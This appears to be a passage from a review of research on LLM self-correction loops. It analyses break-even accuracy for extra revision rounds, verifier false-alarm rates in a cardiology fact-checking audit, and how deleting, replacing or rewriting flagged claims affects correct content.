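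Tao and colleagues go further and argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty without external information. That is too strong for mathematics, where the question already determines the answer and more computation may find it. In Wan and colleagues' method, the model writes out the task's variables and constraints before solving it again. With GPT-4o, this raised average accuracy on five tasks from 34% to 51% in one step, without outside help, although putting the same instructions in the first prompt might have worked as well. Tao and colleagues' results also include an exception, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on questions about the order of events when it revised and 53.0% when it answered afresh. Their table marks this difference as significant, although they write that no model gained significantly.

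The argument is more convincing for facts, since reflection cannot supply a birth date that the model never learned. Another model's answer can supply missing information, but it can also mislead. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from the weaker Mistral on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, about the level of Llama's own first answers. Tao and colleagues' results would predict this one-time jump to the stronger model's level.

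### Loops that reject right answers

Most pipelines revise only what a verifier rejects, which should lower the break rate. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested such a loop in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They used eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common sense.

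The model writes its solution one step at a time and then judges whether the answer is correct. If it decides the answer is wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, goes back to the step before it and solves the rest again. This repeats until the model accepts an answer, finds no faulty step or runs out of attempts. When an oracle supplied the true verdicts, the loop improved accuracy by 20% to 40%. When the models judged their own answers, the loop spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

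Samanta and colleagues also took nine verdicts at a time and tried different thresholds for revising an answer. The last column applies the break-even formula to their rates.

| Revise if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers passed | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict says "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
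| Most of nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

With a single verdict, the loop would help only where fewer than about 36% of the answers were initially right. Voting hardly changed this threshold. Requiring all nine verdicts to agree nearly halved both the number of right answers made wrong and the number of wrong answers repaired. A simple majority of nine did no better than a single verdict, which fits the earlier point that voting reduces random variation but does not catch errors the model consistently misses.

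The verifier also passed a smaller share of right answers in later rounds. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models increasingly fail to recognise correct answers, but selection could produce the same pattern. Right answers leave the loop when the verifier passes them, so only those it has already rejected remain. For example, if a verifier has a 90% chance of passing each of 70 right answers and a 20% chance of passing each of another 30, it would pass 69% of them in the first round. If revision leaves the rejected answers intact, it would pass 36% of the remainder in the second round and 22% in the third, even though its chance of passing any given answer hasn't changed. Under either explanation, a flag in a late round is weaker evidence of an error than a flag in the first.

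### When to stop and which answer to return

How the loop ended was a good indication of whether to trust the result. When the model accepted its answer, 2.5% of the initially right answers had become wrong and 6.4% of the initially wrong ones had become right. When the model judged an answer wrong but then found no faulty step, the rates were 51.3% and 2.0%. When the loop ran out of attempts, they were 77.4% and 5.4%.

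Samanta and colleagues therefore kept the revised answer only if the model had accepted it, and otherwise returned the first answer. This loses a few corrections but avoids most of the damage, and it requires only storing the first answer. With this rule, the loop raised accuracy at nearly every iteration and beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification with every model except the smallest Llama.

The size of the gain is less clear when the paper breaks results down by how the loop ended. For accepted answers, it calculates a "net lift" of 3.9 points by subtracting 2.5% from 6.4%. By the paper's definitions, 6.4% is the share of wrong answers that were corrected and 2.5% is the share of right answers that became wrong. These are percentages of different groups, so subtracting them doesn't give the change in accuracy. At these rates, the loop improves accuracy only if the model starts below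 72%. The rule makes the loop useful in many more cases than before, but a model that starts at 90% could still lose accuracy.

A designer could also measure $f$ and $b$ on a labelled sample and stop when accuracy reaches $f/(f+b)$. Reitich found that such estimates predicted accuracy on new problems from the same source, but could fail when the mix of easy and hard problems changed, because the two groups had different rates. Separate rates for each group gave better predictions, but in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, visible features of the questions explained little of the variation. It may be difficult to tell from a question alone whether another round will help, which makes signals from the loop itself more useful.

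### Rounds that continue to help

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrary evidence from models without outside feedback. The system writes eight independent solutions, refines each over four rounds and takes a majority vote. In each round, the model continues or rewrites its solution, criticises it and corrects it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 25.7% with this method, compared with 13.2% for a vote on eight unrefined solutions. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.5% to 24.9%.

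In later rounds, the system continued to correct wrong answers and rarely changed right ones to wrong ones. However, Bilal and colleagues counted these changes in the majority vote. Changes to individual solutions were noisy and, for some models and rounds, did more harm than good. In a geometry problem with the answer 28°, one of the eight solutions was right after the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth. The majority vote was still right because five solutions ended at 28°, but a pipeline with only the changed solution would have returned the wrong answer.

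The comparison also favours refinement by giving it much more computation. Eight solutions with four rounds of three calls each need 104 calls, while the plain vote needs eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods with equal computation. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the number of rounds. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems where each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight solutions scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% with two, three, four and five rounds. Ministral-8B did best with two rounds.

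Finding errors seems to have contributed little to the improvement. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with the plain vote, 58.0% with the full system, and 55.6% with the full system minus the criticism step. Most of the gain therefore came from reworking the solutions. This supports Tao and colleagues' description of revision as re-generation but contradicts their claim that revision can't help.

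Feedback from a program gives stronger results. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have a model translate a puzzle into answer set programming, a language for logical rules and exceptions. A solver runs the program, and the model reads its output and either accepts the result or rewrites the program. Average accuracy for five models on six benchmarks rose from 54.6% without revisions to 78.0% with them:

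| Model | Without revisions | With revisions | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 5.43 |

Revision with solver feedback mainly removed syntax errors. On three sets of puzzles, the reasoning models' programs had 360 syntax errors before revision and 18 afterwards. Programs that ran but gave a wrong solution increased from 117 to 127, and programs with no solution fell only from 116 to 104. The drop in syntax errors accounts for 342 of the 352 failures that revision removed. Some programs with syntax errors probably contained logical mistakes too, so the models may have repaired more faulty logic than these totals show. But a solver returns no error when a program runs correctly and solves the wrong puzzle, so the model has to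 notice the mistake itself, and it often failed to. Among the results that the models accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3.

*AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tools to check the answer itself. In one example, Jamie buys one chocolate bar at price *c* and three vanilla bars at *c* + 2, while Kevin buys five chocolate bars. The model's answer for the total is 8*c* + 6. It uses an algebra program to subtract this from the sum of the purchases. The result is *c* instead of zero, so the answer fails the check and the model revises it. If the model keeps the same answer after a failed check, the system revises the check instead, which protects correct answers from faulty checks.

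AMTFV fixed 18.4% of wrong answers and broke 2.8% of right ones over up to three rounds with models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite families. It therefore breaks even when about 87% of the initial answers are right. ProgCo, an earlier method in which the model writes a program to verify its answer, fixed 9.4% and broke 3.7%, so it breaks even at 72%. Running ProgCo's checks in Python raised its break-even accuracy only to 74%.

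### Why stronger models gain less

Better feedback raises the break-even point, but better models also start closer to it or beyond it. Zou and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning off, the model solved 44.1% of 170 competition problems before correction, and all eight correction methods improved on that. With reasoning on, it solved 88.8% before correction. Seven of the methods then lowered its accuracy, and the eighth, AMTFV, gained one problem. The model had already solved all 120 problems in four of the five problem sets, so correction could only lower accuracy there, and Self-Refine changed six of those correct answers to wrong ones.

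On the number puzzles, Self-Refine led DeepSeek-R1 to fix 5 of its 15 wrong answers, or one-third, the same share as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 broke 45% of its right answers, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. By both rates, it was at least as good at revising. Yet its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because it had 83 right answers before revision, while GPT-4o had 17.

The errors that a strong model still makes may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models up to three rounds to correct their wrong answers to 500 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, and both were still improving in the third round. DeepSeek-Chat, which started at 94% accuracy, fixed 20% of its errors in the first round and made no further progress.

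Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. The models classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, and the rest as faulty logic or misreadings of the problem. But the models labelled their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat had only 30, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rounds turned right answers wrong, or whether they improved accuracy overall. GPT-3.5 fixed 114 answers, so its accuracy would still have risen if it had also broken a third of the 332 it initially got right. DeepSeek-Chat fixed only six, so breaking six of its 470 initially right answers (1.3%) would have cancelled the gain.

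Stronger models do make better use of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the fewest revisions in Ishay and Lee's tests and accepted the fewest wrong results. Even so, its score on one set of logic questions was 97.5% without revisions and 93.8% with them. A further round is therefore justified for strong models only if the feedback identifies real errors, and simply asking the model to look again is more likely to do harm.

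### What carries over to factual text

These experiments mostly use reasoning problems with one right answer. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing factual writing, with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both have short answers, and the models answered without searching for information.

A factual pipeline that searches is in some respects closer to the solver experiments, because evidence can contradict a wrong date as plainly as a solver reports a syntax error. When the evidence doesn't mention a claim, the pipeline has no clear sign of whether anything is wrong, as when a program runs but solves the wrong puzzle. Most of the new information arrives in the first round. A second round with the same searches and verifier can catch mistakes that the rewriter introduced, but it will probably repeat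 most of the first round's other verdicts. A new search is more likely to find something that the first round missed.

The medical pipeline described earlier returns its latest version when it runs out of rounds, which is the kind of ending that did the most damage in Samanta and colleagues' tests. But returning to the first draft also needs adapting for long answers, because restoring a whole draft would bring back every error the pipeline had corrected. It might be better to restore only the claims that the verifier keeps flagging but can't cite evidence against.

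The larger difference is that a factual pipeline can delete a claim, while a mathematics problem always needs an answer. Suppose each round deletes a share $d_w$ of the false claims and a smaller share $d_r$ of the true ones. The ratio of true to false claims is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1-d_r}{1-d_w} > 1$$

Factual precision therefore rises in every round, whatever the starting accuracy, but there is still a break-even point in the number of claims deleted. Once precision exceeds $d_w/(d_w+d_r)$, a round deletes more true claims than false ones. This is the earlier break-even formula with deletion rates in place of fix and break rates.

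Suppose a draft has 16 true and 8 false claims, and each round of a pipeline deletes 40% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The threshold is 80%.

| Round | True claims deleted | False claims deleted | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 87% |

The third round raises precision by five points even though it removes more true claims than false ones. A designer who stops only when precision stops rising would keep adding rounds well past the third.

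## How often verifiers reject claims that were correct

Deleting or rewriting a flagged claim helps only if the claim was wrong, but many evaluations count every flag as an error found. Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 claims that their cardiology pipeline refuted on its first pass. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims were true hallucinations, depending on how the pipeline searched the guidelines.

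### The cardiology audit

The study's 160 questions covered four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred questions described a patient, and 60 asked for facts such as a diagnostic threshold. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and GPT-4.1-mini checked them.

The researchers compared four set-ups for retrieving guideline passages for the verifier. The simplest kept most tables whole, and the other three split them into single recommendations. Of these three, one searched all four guidelines, one only the relevant guideline, and one only the relevant section. Each set-up ran three times on every question, which gave 1,920 final answers. Each run started from a new draft, which all four set-ups checked.

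The audit sorted the flags into four classes. The paper doesn't give an example of each, so most of the examples below are hypothetical. They concern atrial high-rate episodes, bursts of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. The guideline sets the threshold for these episodes at 170 beats per minute.

- True hallucination (284 flags): the claim contradicts the guideline, for instance by giving the threshold as 175. GPT-5.4 really made this mistake in two answers, and the verifier accepted it both times.
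- Verifier error (235 flags): the claim agrees with the guideline, but the verifier refutes it. It might compare a correct 170 with a number that the retrieved passage gives for a different condition.
- Cross-source deviation (50 flags): another source supports the claim and the guideline doesn't contradict it. An answer might add a monitoring interval from an American guideline. The verifier should have called such a claim unverifiable.
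- Version mismatch (37 flags): the claim follows a different edition of the guideline, such as a threshold that the current edition has changed.

A doctor who wants current advice would also count an outdated threshold as an error. Including the version mismatches as errors raises the share of useful flags to 53%, so nearly half the flags would still be false alarms.

The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, because different runs or set-ups often flagged the same claim. Of those claims, 59 were true hallucinations. The recall columns below give the share of those 59 that each set-up caught, first in an average run and then in three runs combined.

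| Passages searched | Flags | True hallucinations | Recall, one run | Recall, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables, all guidelines | 141 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Single recommendations, all guidelines | 154 | 46.8% | 38% | 71% |
| Relevant guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 38% | 73% |
| Relevant section only | 154 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Searching only the relevant section gave the best precision and recall. However, the researchers knew which section was relevant because they had written each question from it, and in a deployed system this would often be unknown.

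### How correction settles on wrong answers

Genuine errors remained in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. Masimov and colleagues describe the fall from 284 hallucinations to 32 as roughly an order of magnitude, but 284 is a count of claims and 32 is a count of answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, or by about a factor of six.

The 1.7% also covers only errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end. In the expert review of accepted claims, a practising internist judged 100 of them without seeing the verdicts. The results imply that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is roughly one wrong claim for every four answers, although the confidence interval runs from one in every 20 answers to one in every two. The pipeline removed most of the errors it found, but its answers were probably much less accurate than the 1.7% suggests.

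The final answers still contained 76 refuted claims, of which 27 were correct. Of the 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to repair, 17 (35%) had been introduced by correction, and six were version mismatches and new errors.

The fate of the distinct claims shows where the damage came from:

| Outcome | 59 true hallucinations | 75 correct claims refuted in error |
|---|---|---|
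| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The pipeline turned two correct claims into errors for every five hallucinations it repaired. It weakened another 17 correct claims, which may be safe but makes the answer less useful.

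A loop converges when the verifier no longer refutes anything, and this happened in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases. But a loop can converge on an error that wasn't in the draft. For example, the draft may correctly give the threshold as 170, while the search returns a passage that gives 180 for another condition. The verifier refutes the claim, and the rewriter changes it to 180. On the next pass, the claim matches the passage, so the verifier accepts it.

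An existing error can also survive because the verifier accepts it once. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this in a five-turn loop for questions about medical images. By the end, an ordinary verifier had falsely accepted 87.7% of the cases that started out wrong. If the turns were independent, a false acceptance rate of 34% per turn would produce about the same total. A better verification method cut the total to 42.7%.

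### What three runs found and what they cost

Three runs together caught nearly twice as many of the known hallucinations as one run. Only about 12% of the hallucinations caught turned up in all three runs, and more than half turned up in just one. Masimov and colleagues attribute this variation to the models' randomness and recommend three runs where recall matters.

The gain is hard to interpret because each run had its own draft. If GPT-5.4 made a mistake in one draft but not in the next, the verifier had nothing to catch the second time, yet the study counted a miss. The verifier's recall on a given draft may therefore have been higher than 35.6% to 41.2%. But the 59 known hallucinations leave out every error that no run flagged, which makes all the recall figures too high. Checking the same draft three times would have shown how much repeated checking adds.

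Pooling the flags also pools the false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a correct claim with probability $\varphi$, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ checks is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^k$$

If a correct claim must pass three independent checks, a 2% chance of wrong rejection per check grows to about 6% overall, and a 27% chance grows to 61%. Real checks tend to wrongly reject the same claims, so the increase would be smaller.

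Pooling the flags from all four set-ups and all three runs gave 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were true hallucinations. Precision was therefore 36.9%, compared with 46.9% for individual flags. It fell because pooling counts each claim once, and true hallucinations were flagged 4.8 times each on average, compared with 3.1 for claims flagged in error. The study doesn't report how many false alarms resulted from pooling three runs of a single set-up.

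A pipeline could act only on claims flagged by at least three of the four set-ups. Of these claims, 50.7% were true hallucinations. This rule would cut false alarms from 101 claims to 37, but it would miss 21 of the 59 hallucinations.

The computing costs were small. One pass through the pipeline cost about 1.7 cents per answer, so three would cost about five cents, and the whole project cost $51.82. The bigger drawback of pooling is that people spend time reviewing false alarms or, if nobody reviews them, the rewriter damages correct claims.

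### What a second verifier changed

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims, using the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini. It refuted 82.4% of the true hallucinations, but also 48% of the claims that the audit had labelled verifier errors. If the pipeline had acted only when both models refuted a claim, the flags would have changed as follows:

| Rule | Flags | True hallucinations | False alarms | Precision |
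|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini refutes | 606 | 284 | 322 | 47% |
| Both models refute | 383 | 234 | 149 | 61% |

Requiring both models to agree would have removed more than half of the false alarms, but also 18% of the hallucinations caught. That is a good trade if a false alarm triggers an automatic rewrite. It would still have left 149 false alarms, perhaps because both models used the same passages and could be misled by the same ones.

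The audit may also have been wrong about some of the 235 claims it labelled verifier errors. The internist confirmed every claim labelled a true hallucination, but the paper describes no such review of the verifier errors. GPT-5.4 refuted 113 of the 235 claims. If all 113 were hallucinations, the original verifier's precision would be 66% instead of 47%. The researchers list these cases for re-examination.

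The second verifier, GPT-5.4, also disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first had accepted, and the internist found that three of those 11 were wrong. Among 89 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 hadn't disputed, only two were wrong. Disagreement between the models is therefore a good way to choose claims for human review.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a similar trade-off for a fact-checker their company sells. The fact-checker counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly rejected 17.5% of the supported ones, compared with 20.3% for the strictest of its three models alone. It also caught slightly fewer unsupported claims, 77.5% compared with 79.5%.

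### Why better drafts make flags less reliable

The cardiology verifier had low precision even though it flagged only a small share of the correct claims. If 452 of the accepted claims were false, then about 5% of all the claims it judged were false. It would have caught about 39% of those and wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct claims. Because correct claims were so much more common, the wrongly flagged ones still outnumbered the false ones it caught.

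In general, let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are false, $r$ the share of false claims that the verifier flags and $\varphi$ the share of true claims that it flags. The verifier's precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\varphi}$$

Qwen-2.5-32B is a verifier with more false alarms. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared its verdicts with human labels and found that it caught 86% of unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the others. In that dataset, 17.4% of the claims were unsupported. The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims from drafts of different quality. The last two columns assume the cardiology outcomes, where correction repaired 64% of the flagged hallucinations and made 20% of the wrongly refuted claims false.

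| False claims in the draft | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | Errors repaired | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% | 150 | 223 | 40% | 96 | 45 |
| 5% | 43 | 256 | 14% | 28 | 51 |
| 2% | 17 | 265 | 6% | 11 | 53 |

As drafts improve, there are fewer errors to catch but just as many false alarms. At these rates, correction does net harm when fewer than about 9% of the draft's claims are false. This threshold is the claim-level version of the break-even accuracy for further rounds. The rates come from two different pipelines, so the exact threshold means little, but a team that upgrades its drafting model and leaves the checking unchanged could end up with final answers that are worse than its drafts.

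To keep at least half of its flags right, a verifier needs a false alarm rate no higher than

$$\varphi \le \frac{\pi r}{1-\pi}$$

At 86% recall, that is 4.5% when one claim in 20 is false and 1.8% when one in 50 is.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a road-crash database system that extra checks made worse. Before checking, 242 of 297 results were correct. The system's judge wrongly rejected 17 of the correct results and accepted 33 of the 55 wrong ones. A version with added rule checks and a vote among five candidate answers repaired six answers but broke 23.

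Low error rates like those in the table are realistic. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory and found fewer than 2% false, even on obscure subjects. But the share of claims that the audit could confirm fell from 94% to 56% as subjects became more obscure. A pipeline that deletes every unconfirmed claim, as SERC does, would remove nearly half of the text on the most obscure subjects, though few of the deleted claims would be known to be false.

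### False alarms with newer models and more searching

Newer models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judge 495 human-labeled claims. Their results imply that it caught 86% of the unsupported claims and rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones (27%), almost the same rates as Qwen's. The claims came from a different benchmark, so this doesn't show that the two models are equally good. The prompt was also strict, requiring the model to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence. Still, if only 5% of claims were false, about 14% of the flags from a verifier with these rates would be correct.

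In reference checking, more searching can lead to more false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models and a simple database lookup on real and fabricated references to scientific papers. False alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. If 2% of the references in submitted papers were fabricated, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the most precise of the independent tools, but only about 16% of the references it flagged would be fabricated. It caught fewer than half of the fabrications in the test.

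Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to five database lookups per reference raised its false alarm rate to 43%, about 3.4 times its rate without lookups. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, but every database lacks some real papers. As with pooling flags, each extra lookup is another chance to reject a correct reference. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details contradict a record.

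### When a false alarm is not false

Some measured false alarms come from mistakes in the labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could spot answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Some judges also flagged answers that had avoided it. When people reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms, none was a real false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different error that the labels didn't cover. Qwen's 27% could be too high for the same reason, because it counts every flag on a claim that the annotators hadn't marked. This is less of a problem for the cardiology study, whose auditors examined each flagged claim.

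Flags are also more reliable when the work being checked has many real problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that, for most systems built on frontier models, fewer than 10% of flags were judged clearly false, even though the test papers contained no planted errors. Most scientific papers have some real weakness, so the share of correct flags can be high. But the same systems' flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

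In medicine too, the share of flags that hold up depends on the type of claim. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel reviewing possible errors in AI-written clinical notes upheld 32.2% of the flags about doses but only 6.1% of those about missing facts. A dose can be checked directly against the transcript, while deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes judgement.

Even fixed rules reject correct answers if they compare wording instead of meaning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrongful rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

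## What correction does to content that was already right

The damage from a false alarm depends on the edit that follows. In the simplest case, the pipeline deletes a true claim, such as the name of someone's school, because a search found no page that mentions it. SERC risks this because it deletes unconfirmed claims.

Deletion can also remove the true part of a claim that was partly wrong. Mulakkayala and colleagues give the example of a news summary saying that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The article supports the 15 years but not the date. Deleting the claim removes both, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" removes only the date. The pipeline's rule-based splitter had left these two atomic claims together, so a better splitter would have prevented the loss.

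Other edits keep a claim but weaken it until the verifier no longer flags it. The cardiology pipeline of Masimov and colleagues weakened 36 of its 160 flagged claims in this way, including 11 of the 18 that another source supported. A correct "check every six months" might become "check regularly", which no guideline passage contradicts. The loop then ends, but the doctor no longer sees how often to check.

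A rewriter can change text that nobody flagged. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a load of slabs wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was only damaged, and it was worth "up to £50,000".

*PURR* (2023), a method for editing hallucinations, sorts edits by how much text they preserve and how they change attribution, which is how well retrieved evidence supports the text. An edit is "huge" if preservation is below 0.5, "bad" if attribution falls by more than 0.1, and "good" if attribution rises by more than 0.3 with preservation above 0.7. A bad edit is also "unnecessary" if attribution was above 0.9 beforehand. By these definitions, an older editor, EFEC, made huge edits to most claims. RARR made far fewer, but some of its edits lowered attribution. In their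 own tests, Gao and colleagues found that RARR raised attribution by up to 13 points while changing 10% to 20% of the text.

The *PURR* categories miss some of the damage described above. An edit that removes one true detail from a long sentence might have a preservation score of 0.9 and leave attribution unchanged, so it would count as neither "huge" nor "bad".

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

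Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing the same texts from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which people marked the passages that the source documents didn't support. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model first screened 2,700 of these texts and flagged 916, which contained 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B then checked every claim against its source and sent 3,014 (38%) for repair.

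One version of the pipeline deleted all 3,014 flagged claims. Another tried to replace each claim with the most similar passage from the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The third version had the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B rewrite each claim. If the rewrite failed, this version tried source text, and deleted the claim only if that failed too. It still deleted 1,642 claims, more than half. Three models then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination. Some of the percentages below come from combining figures in the paper.

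| Measure | Untouched | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Hallucination found by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucination found by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucination found by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Every judge ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucination and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both.

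Much of the lost text was probably correct, given the verifier's 27% false alarm rate described earlier. On the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, the verifier had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.858. Deleting everything it flagged would raise the share of supported claims from 82.6% to 96.1%, but it would also remove about three claims that the annotators had accepted for every two errors.

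The amount of text kept also doesn't reliably show how much damage a correction did. In a restaurant description, the verifier rejected a claim that the ambience was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The replacement method swapped in a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". Under the study's measures, that counts as retained content, although the answer no longer describes the ambience. Rewriting did better and kept "classy and casual". It also did well on a set of computer instructions, where it changed the incorrect name of a settings section and left the rest of the step readable.

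The first screening wrongly flagged 176 answers that the annotators had marked as clean, and the pipeline edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims from each edited answer. The 176 answers together kept 74.6% of their text with deletion and 90.0% with rewriting. Another 1,581 clean answers passed the screening unchanged, so the pipeline edited about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set. Screening whole answers first therefore protected most of the clean ones, but it also let through 203 answers that contained hallucinations.

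### How much the judges can tell

The judges' estimates of the improvement varied widely. Deletion lowered the share of answers with a hallucination by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Cohen's kappa between the judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were also far too strict. Before any repair, Qwen correctly passed only 25.6% of the clean answers, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the edits to clean answers damaged them or removed errors that the annotators had missed.

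Strict judges also favour deletion, because a shorter answer gives them less to object to. Suppose a judge objects to claims at random, and a pipeline keeps a random share *s* of them. If a share *c* of the answers passed before, the share that passes afterwards is roughly

$$c^{\,s}$$

The deletion version kept 62% of the claims. By this formula, deleting 38% of claims at random would lower the share of answers with a hallucination from 93.6% to about 82% for Qwen, from 91.4% to 78% for Llama and from 99.2% to 95% for Gemma. The measured shares were 54%, 65% and 95%. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats all answers as equally long and equally accurate. The comparison suggests that the deletion version targeted errors for Qwen and Llama, while Gemma's small drop could have come from shortening the answers.

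Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier, so it was likely to approve text from which it had already removed the claims it would reject. This makes Llama's 26-point reduction more trustworthy than Qwen's 39-point reduction. No one rated whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, so the study can't establish which repair readers would prefer.

### What repeated editing does to a document

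Each round of a pipeline gives the rewriter another chance to alter text that was already correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in ordinary editing work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result would match the original ledger.

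Each model carried out ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on a document of a few thousand tokens. For each edit, it received only the current files, the new instruction and some related documents it didn't need. A program for each field then compared the content of the result with that of the original, so 0.2 kg of butter counted as equal to 200 g. On average, the 19 models lost half the content.

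| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

Laban and colleagues then separated deletion from corruption in the 38 fields where a program could count the main elements, such as the entries in a ledger. If the original has $n$ elements, the result has $m$, and the similarity score is $s$, then

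$$\text{deletion} = 1-\min\left(\frac{m}{n},1\right), \qquad \text{corruption} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},1\right)-s$$

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 entries and a score of 0.80, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for 15. For the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it made up 22% to 27%, and most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong.

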